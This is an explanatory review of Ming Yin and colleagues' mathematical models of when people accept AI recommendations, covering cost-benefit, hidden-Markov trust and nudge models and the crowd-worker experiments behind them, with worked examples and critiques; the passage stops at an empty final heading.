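# Ming Yin's models of when people accept AI recommendations

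## Weighing the AI's confidence against one's own (2022)

Ming Yin is an associate professor of computer science at Purdue University. According to her Purdue faculty profile, *Ming Yin*, she uses experiments and computational models, and one of her two main subjects is how to design intelligent systems that people can understand and trust. Part of that work concerns AI-assisted decision making, in which an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For instance, a trading tool may suggest selling a stock, and the investor decides whether to sell. Since 2022, Yin and her co-authors have published mathematical models that predict whether the person will accept the recommendation. Accepting it is an act of reliance, which can be observed, whereas trust is the person's inner disposition towards the AI, which researchers have to infer.

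The models followed several experiments on what makes people rely on an AI. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people predicted the outcomes of forty speed dates. Each person answered, saw the AI's prediction and could then change the answer. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people read nothing about the AI's accuracy, while others read that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data. People who read 90% or 95% followed the AI more often. The effect shrank but did not disappear after everyone learned that the AI had got 80% of the first twenty cases right.

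Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, first studied reliance without telling people how accurate the AI was. Their 301 subjects began with twenty cases on which people tend to feel confident. Three versions of the AI were all 70% accurate on these cases, but they matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. On ten later cases, where all three versions gave the same advice, people relied more on the AI that had agreed with them more, even when its advice was wrong. In a second experiment, with 466 subjects, Lu and Yin revealed the AI's overall accuracy after the first twenty cases. Accuracy then affected reliance, and earlier agreement no longer did.

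These experiments established that accuracy and agreement matter, but not how likely a person who is fairly sure of one answer is to give way to an AI that is 70% sure of the other. Computer scientists needed such probabilities to design AI advisers around human behaviour, and often relied on a crude assumption instead, such as that people accept whenever the AI's confidence passes some threshold. In *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, Wang, Lu and Yin (2022) tried to replace that assumption with a model fitted to real decisions.

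### What accepting is worth

In the 2022 model, a person works through a series of cases, each with two possible answers. For each case the AI shows a recommendation and its confidence, *c*, the probability it gives to that recommendation being right. Because there are only two possible answers, *c* is at least 0.5. The person also has an independent judgement, the answer they would give without the AI, and a self-confidence, *s*, which is how likely they think that judgement is to be right. They then accept the recommendation or reject it by giving the other answer. A right final decision has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one has a payoff of −β, so β measures the stakes. The person receives no feedback, so the model leaves out trust that changes with experience.

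Wang and colleagues split the decision into two steps. The person estimates the value of accepting and of rejecting the AI's recommendation, then chooses between them with some randomness. The researchers tried several versions of each step, so their cost-benefit model is a family of models.

The simplest version of the first step is expected utility, in which the person takes the AI's confidence at face value. Accepting brings 1 with probability *c* and costs β otherwise:

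value of accepting = (1 + β)c − β

value of rejecting = 1 − (1 + β)c

An alternative comes from cumulative prospect theory, an account of risky choice in behavioural economics which holds that people distort probabilities before acting on them. Here the person replaces *c* with a weighted probability:

w(p) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

When k is 1, the function leaves probabilities unchanged. When k is below 1, it lowers every probability between 0.5 and 1 towards 0.5, so 0.8 feels like less than 0.8. When k is above 1, it raises them towards 1.

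Subtracting the value of rejecting from the value of accepting gives

(1 + β)(2w − 1).

In this expression, raising the penalty widens the gap between the two actions but cannot turn a preference for accepting into a preference for rejecting, because a wrong rejection carries the same penalty as a wrong acceptance. The preference would reverse only if w crossed one half, and changing k cannot make it do so because w(0.5) = 0.5 for every k.

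### Merging two opinions

So far the person has no opinion about the case itself. To add one, let *h* be the person's own probability that the AI's recommendation is right. If the two agree, h equals s, and if they disagree, h is 1 − s. Suppose the AI is 0.7 confident and the person disagrees with a self-confidence of 0.6, so that h is 0.4. Wang and colleagues considered four ways in which the person might combine c and h:

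- **Averaging** takes the midpoint, here 0.55.
- **Naive Bayes** treats the two opinions as independent pieces of evidence and gives ch / (ch + (1 − c)(1 − h)), here 0.28/0.46, or about 0.61. When the two sides agree, the result is more certain than either: 0.6 and 0.6 make 0.69.
- **Weighted mean log-odds** averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability, here about 0.555.
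- **Adjusted naive Bayes** first shrinks both opinions towards 0.5, by an amount that depends on a parameter γ between 0 and 1, and then applies naive Bayes. At γ = 1 there is no shrinking, and at γ = 0 both opinions count for nothing.

The last three all add L(c) and L(h) and multiply the sum by γ, where L(p) is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). γ is 1 for naive Bayes and one half for the mean log-odds. The weighting function w multiplies the log-odds again, by k. The person's final belief in the AI's recommendation depends on k and γ only through their product, so the two cannot be estimated separately from data on acceptance, however much there is.

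When the person and the AI disagree, all four rules also put the merged probability for the AI's answer above one half if and only if the AI's confidence exceeds the person's self-confidence. The rules differ only in how far from one half they put it.

### From value to choice

For the second step, the researchers tried three rules. Under the ε-greedy rule, the person takes the more valuable action but errs at a constant rate. Under the logit rule, errors become rarer as the gap in value grows, and a parameter δ sets how sensitive the person is to that gap. The double hurdle rule adds inertia to the logit rule. With probability π, the person repeats the previous decision to accept or reject, regardless of the values.

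A final adjustment lets agreement act on the choice directly. If the person's independent judgement matches the AI's, the probability of accepting goes up, and if not, it goes down, in both cases by more when self-confidence is high. Two parameters, η and θ, set the strength of the adjustment for accepting and for rejecting. Combined with the logit rule, it gives

log-odds of accepting = δ(1 + β)(2w − 1) ± (η + θ)(s − 0.5),

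with a plus for agreement and a minus for disagreement. A person's own opinion thus enters twice, once in estimating how likely the AI is to be right and again in choosing.

The table extends the example to a probability, using the values of k that Wang and colleagues estimated at two levels of stakes. The other settings (γ = 1, δ = 1 and η + θ = 4) are illustrative.

| | High stakes (β = 2, k = 0.63) | Low stakes (β = 0.5, k = 1.99) |
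|---|---|---|
| Merged confidence (naive Bayes) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| After weighting | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Value of accepting minus rejecting | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Probability of accepting, before the agreement adjustment | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Probability of accepting, after it | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Without the weighting function (k = 1), the order would be reversed. The probability of accepting before the agreement adjustment would be 0.66 at high stakes and 0.58 at low stakes, because a larger penalty increases the advantage of the side that looks more likely to be right. For the model to produce lower acceptance at high stakes in a case like this, another parameter must also change with the stakes.

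### The loan experiment

To fit the models, Wang and colleagues used past loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending platform. Subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw seven facts about a loan and its applicant, such as the interest rate and the applicant's income, and predicted whether the applicant would default. In a pilot study, 211 people judged 40 loans each without an AI and stated their confidence. In the main experiment, 404 other people judged 40 loans each while seeing an AI's recommendation and confidence. The researchers had adjusted the AI's confidence scores to match how often it was right, and told the subjects so.

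Participants earned 10 points for each right answer. For each wrong answer, the 214 people in the high-penalty group lost 20 points (β = 2), and the 190 in the low-penalty group lost 5 points (β = 0.5). Every 400 points were worth one dollar, so the 20-point penalty amounted to five cents.

The researchers scored each model by its negative log-likelihood. For every decision, a model gives a probability to what the person actually did, and the score is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A model that gives 0.9 to the action taken scores 0.11 and one that gives 0.5 scores 0.69, so lower is better. To avoid rewarding models for memorising their data, the researchers used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the subjects in each group into five parts, fitted the model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used once for testing. The baseline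 was logistic regression, a standard statistical method that had beaten the other off-the-shelf methods they tried. It predicted acceptance directly from the facts of the loan, the recommendation and the AI's confidence.

The models that left out the person's own judgement all scored worse than logistic regression. The best of them used the ε-greedy rule. The AI's confidence never falls below 0.5, so accepting is never the less valuable action in these models, and the ε-greedy rule predicts practically the same acceptance rate for every loan. This nearly constant rate predicted people's decisions better than the formulas that responded to the AI's confidence.

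The models improved when they took people's own judgement into account. The agreement adjustment significantly improved every combination of value and choice rules in the high-penalty group, with a similar trend in the low-penalty group. Merging the AI's confidence with the person's own improved every model that used the logit rule. The best results in both groups came from using the agreement adjustment and merged confidence together, with adjusted naive Bayes as the merging rule. The estimate of π was zero throughout, so there was no sign that people repeated their last action out of habit.

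Even the best versions only matched logistic regression on average, though their scores varied less from one fold to the next. They also used data that the baseline lacked, from the pilot study of how people judge loans unaided. Since the cost-benefit model did not predict better, the case for it rests on its parameters being interpretable. Some of those parameters added little, because once the human adjustments were included, the choice between expected utility and probability weighting made no significant difference to the fit. The experiment is good evidence that people's own opinions affect their reliance on the AI, but weak evidence that people distort probabilities as prospect theory describes.

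### Stakes

Wang and colleagues fitted the model separately to the two groups. The average estimate of k was 0.63 under the high penalty and 1.99 under the low one. They interpreted this as people discounting moderate confidence when the penalty for errors is high and inflating it when the penalty is low. Because k and γ affect the model only through their product, the estimate for the low-penalty group is hard to interpret alone. If γ were one half, a k of 1.99 would leave the sum of the two log-odds almost unchanged. The estimate for the high-penalty group is safer to interpret, since γ cannot exceed 1 and the product must therefore be 0.63 or less.

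To avoid this difficulty, the researchers also compared the final belief that k and γ jointly produce. For most combinations of AI confidence and human opinion, belief in the AI's recommendation was lower under the high penalty. The difference was largest when the AI was not very confident and the person was close to undecided. Agreement also mattered more under the high penalty. At the same level of belief in the AI, people in the high-penalty group were more likely than those in the low-penalty group to accept a recommendation they agreed with. They were less likely to accept one they disagreed with, especially when they were confident in their own opinion.

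This seems to conflict with the 2019 speed-dating experiment, in which Yin and colleagues found no significant effect of the amount at stake. But in 2019 some people earned ten cents for each correct answer and others earned a flat fee, so nobody could lose money by being wrong. In 2022 the reward stayed fixed and the loss varied. The 2019 result also comes from comparing how often people followed the AI, whereas the 2022 result comes from comparing fitted models. Wang and colleagues report a small spread around each k, but it comes from five fits, any two of which share three quarters of their subjects. A direct test with more than cents at risk is needed to show whether larger losses reliably make people keep to their own judgement.

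### An average person's opinion

The weakest part of the study is its estimate of people's independent judgement. Subjects in the main experiment saw the loan and the AI's recommendation together and never said what they would have answered alone, so Wang and colleagues predicted it. They averaged the pilot subjects' stated probabilities for each loan and trained a neural network to predict that average from the facts of the loan. The network predicted the average person's answer with an accuracy of 0.783, and its error on confidence averaged 0.056.

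For roughly one loan in five, the model starts from the wrong answer even for the average person, and individuals also differ from that average. The model predicts the same probability of acceptance for two people who see the same loan and recommendation, even if one agrees with the AI and the other does not. Averaging can also hide people's confidence. If half the pilot subjects are 90% sure of a default and the other half are 90% sure of repayment, the average is 0.5, and the model treats them all as undecided.

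Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in this prediction could limit their models. The errors probably weaken the measured influence of human judgement, which makes finding any influence more impressive. They also make the exact form of the merging rule harder to trust, because that form depends on knowing h accurately. Yin's earlier experiments avoided the problem by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, with the drawback that people had to commit themselves first.

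### When the two opinions share their evidence

Naive Bayes is the right way to merge two opinions only if they rest on separate evidence and neither answer was more likely to begin with. A person and an AI reading the same loan application do not have separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out the harm from ignoring this overlap. It models people who know how reliable they and the AI are, but who treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, a mistake called correlation neglect.

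In the theory the person estimates an unknown quantity, and the loss is the squared error. The person's prior knowledge has precision τ₀ (precision is one divided by the variance), their own information has precision τH, and the AI's signal has precision τA. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Alone, the person's expected loss is 1/(τ₀ + τH). With the AI's advice it becomes

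1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA.

The first term is the loss if the evidence were separate. The second grows with overlap, partly because the AI adds less new information and partly because the person counts the shared evidence twice. If the overlap λ is below one half, advice always helps. Above one half, it makes the person's judgment worse until the AI's precision exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τH). With τ₀ and τH both equal to 1 and an overlap of 0.67, the advice does harm until the AI's precision reaches 0.68, about two thirds of the person's own. Once the AI's precision passes about 1.10, the AI alone does better than the person it is advising. A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would never be worse off for seeing the advice.

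Amin and colleagues offer no data, and they assume the behaviour that Wang and colleagues were testing for. The two are connected by γ, which should depend on how much evidence the person and the AI share. If both reach the same probability from the same evidence, combining their judgements should leave that probability unchanged, which adjusted naive Bayes does when γ is one half. If they share no evidence, γ should be 1. An estimate of γ could therefore show how far people allow for shared evidence, but the 2022 model cannot be used to estimate it while k is also free to vary.

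Better evidence comes from experiments that record what people think both with and without the AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. In the model that best described the radiologists, they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, as in naive Bayes, but gave it too little weight. Adjusted naive Bayes cannot represent that combination because it discounts both opinions equally.

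A second experiment counts against the Bayesian form itself. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from 377 people, who judged whether the person in a photograph was over 21 before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. A flexible version of Bayes' rule that assumes independence predicted the changes less well than two non-Bayesian rules, and it did badly when people's first beliefs were extreme. When people put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less and the AI recommended "over 21", their average belief rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. Naive Bayes with an adviser who is right 76% of the time, as this AI was, would raise it only to about 7.5%. Plain averaging would raise it to 39%, which is much closer, although averaging had predicted less well than adjusted naive Bayes on the loan data. The researchers told about half of the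 subjects how often the AI was right, and this group changed their beliefs in much the same way as the rest. However, nobody saw a confidence score for the individual photograph, and people may combine opinions differently when they have one.

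## Trust that changes with experience (2023)

The people in the loan experiment never learned whether their decisions were right, so Wang and colleagues could leave the effects of experience out of their model. Outside the laboratory, people often find out, and they may hesitate to accept advice from an AI that has just been wrong. Li, Lu and Yin (2023) built a model for that situation in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Their model replaces the weighing of costs and benefits with a hidden level of trust that changes as the person receives feedback.

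### The psychology behind the model

The idea comes from research on automation such as autopilots and factory controllers. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust influences whether people rely on a machine but does not determine it. An operator who trusts a controller may be too busy to switch it on, and one who is sure of their own skill may prefer to work by hand.

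Lee and See described a loop in which trust leads people to use automation, using it shows them how well it works, and what they see changes their trust. A fault lowers trust most at first but goes on lowering it for a while, and trust also takes time to recover. In an earlier experiment by Lee and a colleague, an equation of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance.

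In *Trust in automation*, a review of 127 studies, Hoff and Bashir (2015) divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust comes from the person's characteristics, situational trust from the circumstances, and learned trust from experience with the system. Li and colleagues included each layer in their equations.

### Three linked parts

Theirs is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes step by step and shapes what researchers can observe. The state is the person's trust, and the observations are acceptances and rejections. Let zₜ be the trust state at case t, xₜ the context (the facts of the case and the stakes) and o the person's characteristics. The feedback from the previous case, eₜ₋₁, records whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted, so it has four possible values. The model then consists of three sets of probabilities:

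initial trust: P(z₁ | x₁, o)

trust transitions: P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, xₜ, eₜ₋₁)

decision: P(accept | zₜ, xₜ, eₜ₋₁)

Each part of the model is a form of logistic regression. Feedback can move the person to another trust state, and it also affects the decision directly. The model takes no direct input from cases before the last one, so an error five cases ago matters only if it left the person in a different state. Li and colleagues tested models with two to six states and chose three, using a criterion that balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters.

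The model does not include the person's independent judgement or the AI's confidence. The context, as Li and colleagues define it, also omits the AI's recommendation, so the decision part receives the facts of the case but not the answer that the person is accepting or rejecting.

### Inferring trust from behaviour

The data don't include people's trust states, so researchers cannot count how often people move between them. Li and colleagues therefore fit the model with expectation-maximization, which starts from a guess at the parameters and alternates two steps. The first uses the current parameters and everything each person did to estimate how probable each state was at each case. The second refits the three regressions, weighting each possible state by its probability. The steps repeat until the fit stops improving.

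After fitting the model, the researchers can infer a new person's trust with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the sequence of states that best explains the person's decisions so far. Twenty cases and three states allow about 3.5 billion sequences. The algorithm avoids comparing them all by keeping only the best sequence leading to each state at each case.

An invented example shows the inference and its weakness. A person in the medium-trust state accepts a recommendation and then learns whether it was right. To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that feedback affects behavior only by changing trust.

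| | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting when in this state | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Chance of being in this state next, if the AI was right | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Chance of being in this state next, if the AI was wrong | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Averaging the chance of acceptance across the states, weighted by how likely the person is to be in each, gives a 72% chance that the person accepts the next recommendation if the AI was right and 63% if it was wrong. Suppose the AI was wrong and the person rejects the next recommendation. The route through low trust has a probability of 0.35 × 0.55, or about 0.19, and the route through medium trust has a probability of 0.55 × 0.30, or about 0.17. The Viterbi algorithm therefore puts the person in the low state, although the medium state is nearly as likely.

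To predict a decision, Li and colleagues start from the person's inferred state, find the most likely next state and choose the most likely action in it. In the example, the most likely next state is medium whether the AI was right or wrong, and the most likely action in that state is to accept. The prediction is therefore "accept" in both cases, so a designer who wants to know how an error affects acceptance would need the underlying probabilities, which still show the nine-point fall.

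### The income experiment

Li and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. After practising on five profiles without AI help, each worker judged 20 profiles from a public dataset. Each profile listed seven facts, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and came with an AI's answer but not its confidence. Workers learned whether they were right immediately after each decision. The researchers chose the profiles so that the AI was right on exactly 15 of each worker's 20.

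The reward and the two penalty levels were the same as in the loan experiment. After removing people who failed an attention check, the researchers had data from 245 subjects, with 118 in the high-penalty group and 127 in the low-penalty group.

They compared the hidden Markov model with five others. Three were general-purpose methods: logistic regression, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and LSTM (a neural network for sequences). These predicted acceptance from the person's characteristics, the context and the last feedback. A fourth was a version of the 2022 cost-benefit model.

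The fifth had trust in it too, but followed a fixed formula adapted from Hu, Akash and colleagues (2019), in *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions*. In that formula three forces pull on a person's trust:

new trust = old trust + a(experience − old trust) + b(accumulated trust − old trust) + c(expectation − old trust)

In Hu and colleagues' model, experience is the latest feedback, accumulated trust is a running average of past trust levels in which recent ones count most, and expectation depends on the person's background. They fitted the model to experiments with 581 and 333 people. Their American participants trusted the machine less than their Indian participants and reacted more strongly when it missed something. The formula puts trust on a single scale and gives the three factors the same weights at every level of trust, whereas a hidden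 Markov model can capture differences in how people with low and high trust respond to an error.

### How well it predicted

Li and colleagues scored predictions of individual decisions with macro-F1, where higher is better. The F1 score for acceptance combines the share of predicted acceptances that happened with the share of actual acceptances that the model predicted. Macro-F1 averages this score with the F1 score for rejection. If people accept 80% of the time, a model that always predicts acceptance is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44 because it scores zero on rejections.

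The hidden Markov model had the highest macro-F1 in five-fold cross-validation. It also came closest to the real acceptance rates after each of the four kinds of feedback. The fixed trust formula sometimes tracked the overall acceptance rate from case to case equally well, but it was significantly worse at predicting individuals. Macro-F1 counts only the predicted action, so the hidden Markov model's scores show that it often picked the right action, not that its probabilities were accurate. These scores also cannot be compared with the negative log-likelihoods of the 2022 study.

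Li and colleagues present their model as an emotional process and the cost-benefit model as a calculation, but their experiment is a weak test between the two. Subjects didn't see the AI's confidence, so the researchers replaced it in the cost-benefit model with the AI's record of right answers so far, giving recent cases more weight. The adapted model also had no estimate of the person's independent judgement, which had brought the cost-benefit models up to the level of logistic regression in 2022. The hidden Markov model therefore outperformed a cost-benefit model that lacked its most useful part. Someone who calmly kept count of the AI's errors would also accept its recommendations more or less often as the count changed, and a hidden Markov model could fit that person well.

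The result does not contradict the 2022 finding that people did not simply repeat their last action. Without feedback, one case gave them little reason to treat the AI differently in the next.

### Feedback and context

Li and colleagues removed the model's inputs one at a time to see which mattered. Predictions got significantly worse when they removed the previous feedback from either the trust transitions or the decision part. Removing the context worsened predictions less, and not significantly when they removed it from the decision part alone. They concluded that feedback affects reliance both directly and through trust, while context, including the stakes, affects it mainly through trust.

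The conclusion about feedback is the better supported of the two. Whether a person accepts "above $50,000" for a given profile should depend on whether the profile looks like a high earner's. A decision part that receives the profile but not the AI's answer can hardly capture this, so the profile may look unimportant only because the model has no good way to use it. The test also removed the stakes together with the seven facts of the profile, so it cannot show the effect of the stakes alone.

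### How trust moved

Li and colleagues then fitted the model to all 245 subjects and compared the transition probabilities under different conditions, averaging over the 500 profiles in their pool. The table groups the differences, in percentage points, by whether trust rose or fell.

| Move between states | High stakes compared with low | AI right compared with wrong, after the person accepted | AI right compared with wrong, after the person rejected |
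|---|---|---|---|
| Low to medium or high | −1.6 | −19.3 | +12.3 |
| Medium to low | −3.0 | −11.5 | −9.0 |
| Medium to high | −1.2 | −0.9 | −8.6 |
| High to medium or low | −2.6 | −14.9 | −0.9 |

Every change in trust was less likely when the stakes were high, which Li and colleagues interpret to mean that trust is more stable when errors have greater consequences. Both the differences and the stakes were small. Every fall in trust was less likely after correct advice than after wrong advice, whether or not the person had accepted the advice.

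Increases in trust follow a less consistent pattern. Li and colleagues added up the changes in the probability of each upward move and found a positive total only where the person had rejected the AI's advice. They inferred that correct advice slightly raises the chance of gaining trust among people who had relied on the AI too little, but not among people who had already accepted its advice. However, the effect after a rejection depended on the starting level of trust, as correct advice made a rise from low trust 12 percentage points more likely and a rise from medium trust almost 9 points less likely.

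The strangest figure is −19.3. Taken literally, it means that among people with low trust who had accepted a recommendation, those who learned it was right were less likely to move to a higher level of trust than those who learned it was wrong. The estimate may rest on too little data, since the AI was wrong in only a quarter of the cases and people in the low-trust state accept recommendations least often. Another possible reason is that feedback also affects decisions directly in the model, so the fitting procedure can offset an odd estimate in one part of the model by adjusting another. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences, so the individual figures are not a safe basis for conclusions.

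### Whether the hidden state is trust

"Trust" is only a label for the states in the model. After fitting it, Li and colleagues calculated how often people in each state would accept the AI's advice, and called the states low, medium and high trust, from least to most accepting. The states could instead reflect anything else that lasts from one case to the next and affects acceptance. Self-confidence is an obvious candidate, since Lee and See report that operators prefer manual control when they are confident in themselves and have little trust in the machine. A run of rejections in the income experiment could therefore come from low trust or high self-confidence. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) represents the two as separate states in a related Markov model, trained on data from 340 participants.

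Researchers can also ask people what they think of the AI. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* (2025) describes a model of the trust that 53 people reported over several weeks of a visual search task. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed a larger set of reports, from an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 cases, the participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future.

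The rating did not change in 67.3% of cases, and it was more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person had expected. This looks more like occasional jumps between states than a steady drift, which favours the general form of the 2023 model. But Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged rating may only mean that the person rounds their answers or ignores small changes of mind.

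They also tested whether model fitting could identify the rule behind a person's beliefs from a record of only ten cases, using simulated people whose rules were known. It succeeded 60% of the time when beliefs never changed and 40% of the time when successes and failures affected beliefs differently. For several other rules it succeeded less than 10% of the time. Li and colleagues had 20 decisions from each person and pooled all their subjects, which gives far more data but requires everyone to share the same transition rules. Li and colleagues left adding different types of decision maker for later work.

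### Beyond the laboratory

The income experiment also avoided the loop that Lee and See described. Subjects learned whether the AI was right even when they had rejected its advice, so their trust could recover without their relying on it. By contrast, a bank that turns down a loan applicant never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. If its staff distrust an AI that recommends lending, they may never see the evidence that would change their minds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not hold where people get no immediate feedback.

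Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested their model only on laypeople doing a task that needs no special knowledge. This limitation is common. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, reviewed recent research on reliance and argued that most of it does not reproduce realistic decisions. In a companion review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) examined 22 papers that measured whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Twenty of the papers used lay users or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis add that few studies follow reliance as it develops over time. Li and colleagues did this, and they used a real AI, but their subjects were paid a few cents to guess strangers' incomes.

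Professionals may well react differently from crowd workers. Lee and See describe a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. If experts react similarly to an AI's errors in their own field, a model fitted to crowd workers will underestimate how much an error reduces experts' trust.

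## How different kinds of AI help shift a decision (2024)

The cost-benefit model and the trust model both predict whether a person accepts a recommendation, so neither applies when an AI helps without making one. For example, a medical tool might only highlight the two most important test results and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) proposed one model for several kinds of help, which predicts the person's final answer rather than whether they accept advice.

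Li and colleagues searched papers published at four conferences from 2018 to 2021 and identified three common kinds of AI help. With immediate advice, the person sees the AI's recommendation and confidence together with the case. With delayed advice, the person answers first and then sees the recommendation. With explanation only, the AI highlights the facts that most influenced its recommendation but hides the recommendation. The model represents each kind as a nudge, meaning a change in how the person weighs the facts of a case. It handles each case separately, so it leaves out changes in trust over time.

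### Judging without help

The model starts from the answer the person would give alone. The facts of a case are a list of numbers, x, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the person gives each fact a weight, w. The person's judgement comes from multiplying each fact by its weight, adding up the results and putting the total through the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

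unaided judgement = σ(w · x)

The answer is yes when the function's output is above 0.5. Suppose a case has two facts, with values 0.8 and 0.5, and a person gives them weights of 1 and −2.4. The total is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, which the function turns into 0.40, so the person says no.

Because people weigh facts differently, Li and colleagues estimate a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single set. They use a group's unaided answers to find the normal distribution closest to the one Bayes' rule would give, which is too hard to compute exactly. For a person they know nothing about, they average the judgement over the whole distribution. If they have seen the person's first answer to a case, they discard the weights that would have produced the opposite answer.

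### The three formulas

Let *a* be +1 if the AI recommends yes and −1 if it recommends no, and let *c* be its confidence. The nudge is a list of shifts, d, with one shift for each fact:

immediate advice: σ((w + a·c·d) · x)

Positive shifts move the person towards the AI's recommendation. Negative shifts move them away from it, as might happen with someone who distrusts AI.

Suppose the AI recommends yes to the person in the example, whose shifts are both 0.5. At an AI confidence of 0.9, both weights rise by 0.45, to 1.45 and −1.95. The judgement becomes 0.55, and the person now says yes. At a confidence of 0.6, the weights rise by only 0.3, so the judgement stays just under 0.50 and the person still says no.

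Delayed advice has two lists of shifts, one for when the AI agrees with the person's first answer and one for when it disagrees:

AI agrees: σ((w + a·d₁) · x)

AI disagrees: σ((w + a·d₂) · x)

The AI's confidence drops out because the person does not see it.

An explanation works differently. The person makes one judgement from the highlighted facts and another from the rest, and then averages the two, with a share of attention *r* going to the highlighted ones:

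explanation only: r·σ(w · highlighted facts) + (1 − r)·σ(w · other facts)

In the example, the first fact alone gives 0.69 and the second alone gives 0.23. If the AI highlights the first and r is 0.7, the result is 0.55 and the person switches to yes. If r is 0.5, the result is 0.46 and the person still says no.

Even if this person pays equal attention to the highlighted facts and the others, the formula moves their judgement from 0.40 to 0.46, because it has no setting for someone who ignores the explanation. An r of about 0.37 would restore the unaided judgement here, but other cases would need different values, and in some no value would work. For example, if the highlighted facts and the others each contribute a total of 2, the unaided judgement is 0.98, but the formula gives 0.88 for any r.

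### The diabetes experiment

Li and colleagues tested the model on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who judged whether patients had diabetes. Each profile listed the patient's gender, age, history of heart disease, body mass index and two measures of blood sugar. The workers practised on five cases with the correct answers, then judged 30 more without feedback. The AI was right 87% of the time, and its explanations highlighted two of these six facts. After the researchers removed inattentive workers, 202 remained. Of these, 53 worked without help, 50 received immediate advice, 53 received delayed advice and 46 saw only explanations.

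The researchers took the distribution of weights from the unaided group, and it predicted an average person's unaided answers with an accuracy of 0.673. For each person in the other groups, they fitted the nudge to half of that person's decisions and predicted the other half. They compared the results with four standard methods and, for immediate advice, with the 2022 cost-benefit model. The table includes logistic regression, the standard method with the best negative log-likelihood throughout.

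| | Immediate advice | Delayed advice | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | | | |
| Nudge model | 0.435 | 0.413 | 0.563 |
| Logistic regression | 0.522 | 0.446 | 0.549 |
| Cost-benefit model | 0.573 | – | – |
| Accuracy of predictions | | | |
| Nudge model | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| Logistic regression | 0.753 | 0.809 | 0.728 |
| F1 score | | | |
| Nudge model | 0.818 | 0.812 | 0.791 |
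| Logistic regression | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.767 |

The nudge model clearly predicted best for immediate advice. Its score of 0.435 means it gave a typical probability of 0.65 to what people did, compared with 0.59 for logistic regression. It also did best on all three measures for delayed advice, but by less, probably because every method could then use the person's first answer. With explanation only, logistic regression did slightly better on two of the three measures. Li and colleagues' claim that their model is consistently better than the alternatives is therefore true for the two kinds of advice but not for explanations.

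The model's advantage over logistic regression was greatest when the researchers had few decisions from each person. With less training data, its predictions became only slightly worse, while those of logistic regression became much worse. This would be useful in practice because new users of an AI tool have made few decisions with it. But logistic regression had to learn each person's behaviour from scratch, whereas the nudge model started with the unaided decisions of 53 other people. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra data rather than the idea of a nudge. A fairer comparison would have given a standard method the same unaided decisions.

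### Changed beliefs or a general pull

Li and colleagues interpret the shifts as changes in how relevant the person believes each fact to be, but the formulas give little support to that reading. The researchers require all of a person's shifts to have the same sign, and the facts are never negative, so a "yes" from the AI can only raise the person's total (if they trust the AI) or lower it (if they don't). Someone who reconsidered the evidence might give more weight to blood sugar and less to age, but the model doesn't allow this. In the example, adding 0.65 times the AI's confidence directly to the total would have had the same effect as the two shifts.

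Under the nudge model, the same advice has more effect when the patient's numbers are high and none when they are all zero, whereas a general pull would be equally strong for every patient. Li and colleagues did not compare their model with one that had a single constant pull. The individual shifts are also hard to estimate, because there are six of them for immediate advice and twelve for delayed advice, and each person made only 15 decisions. The experiment shows that the model predicts the effect of advice well, but it does not show that people change their minds about the facts.

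### Reflective and intuitive thinkers

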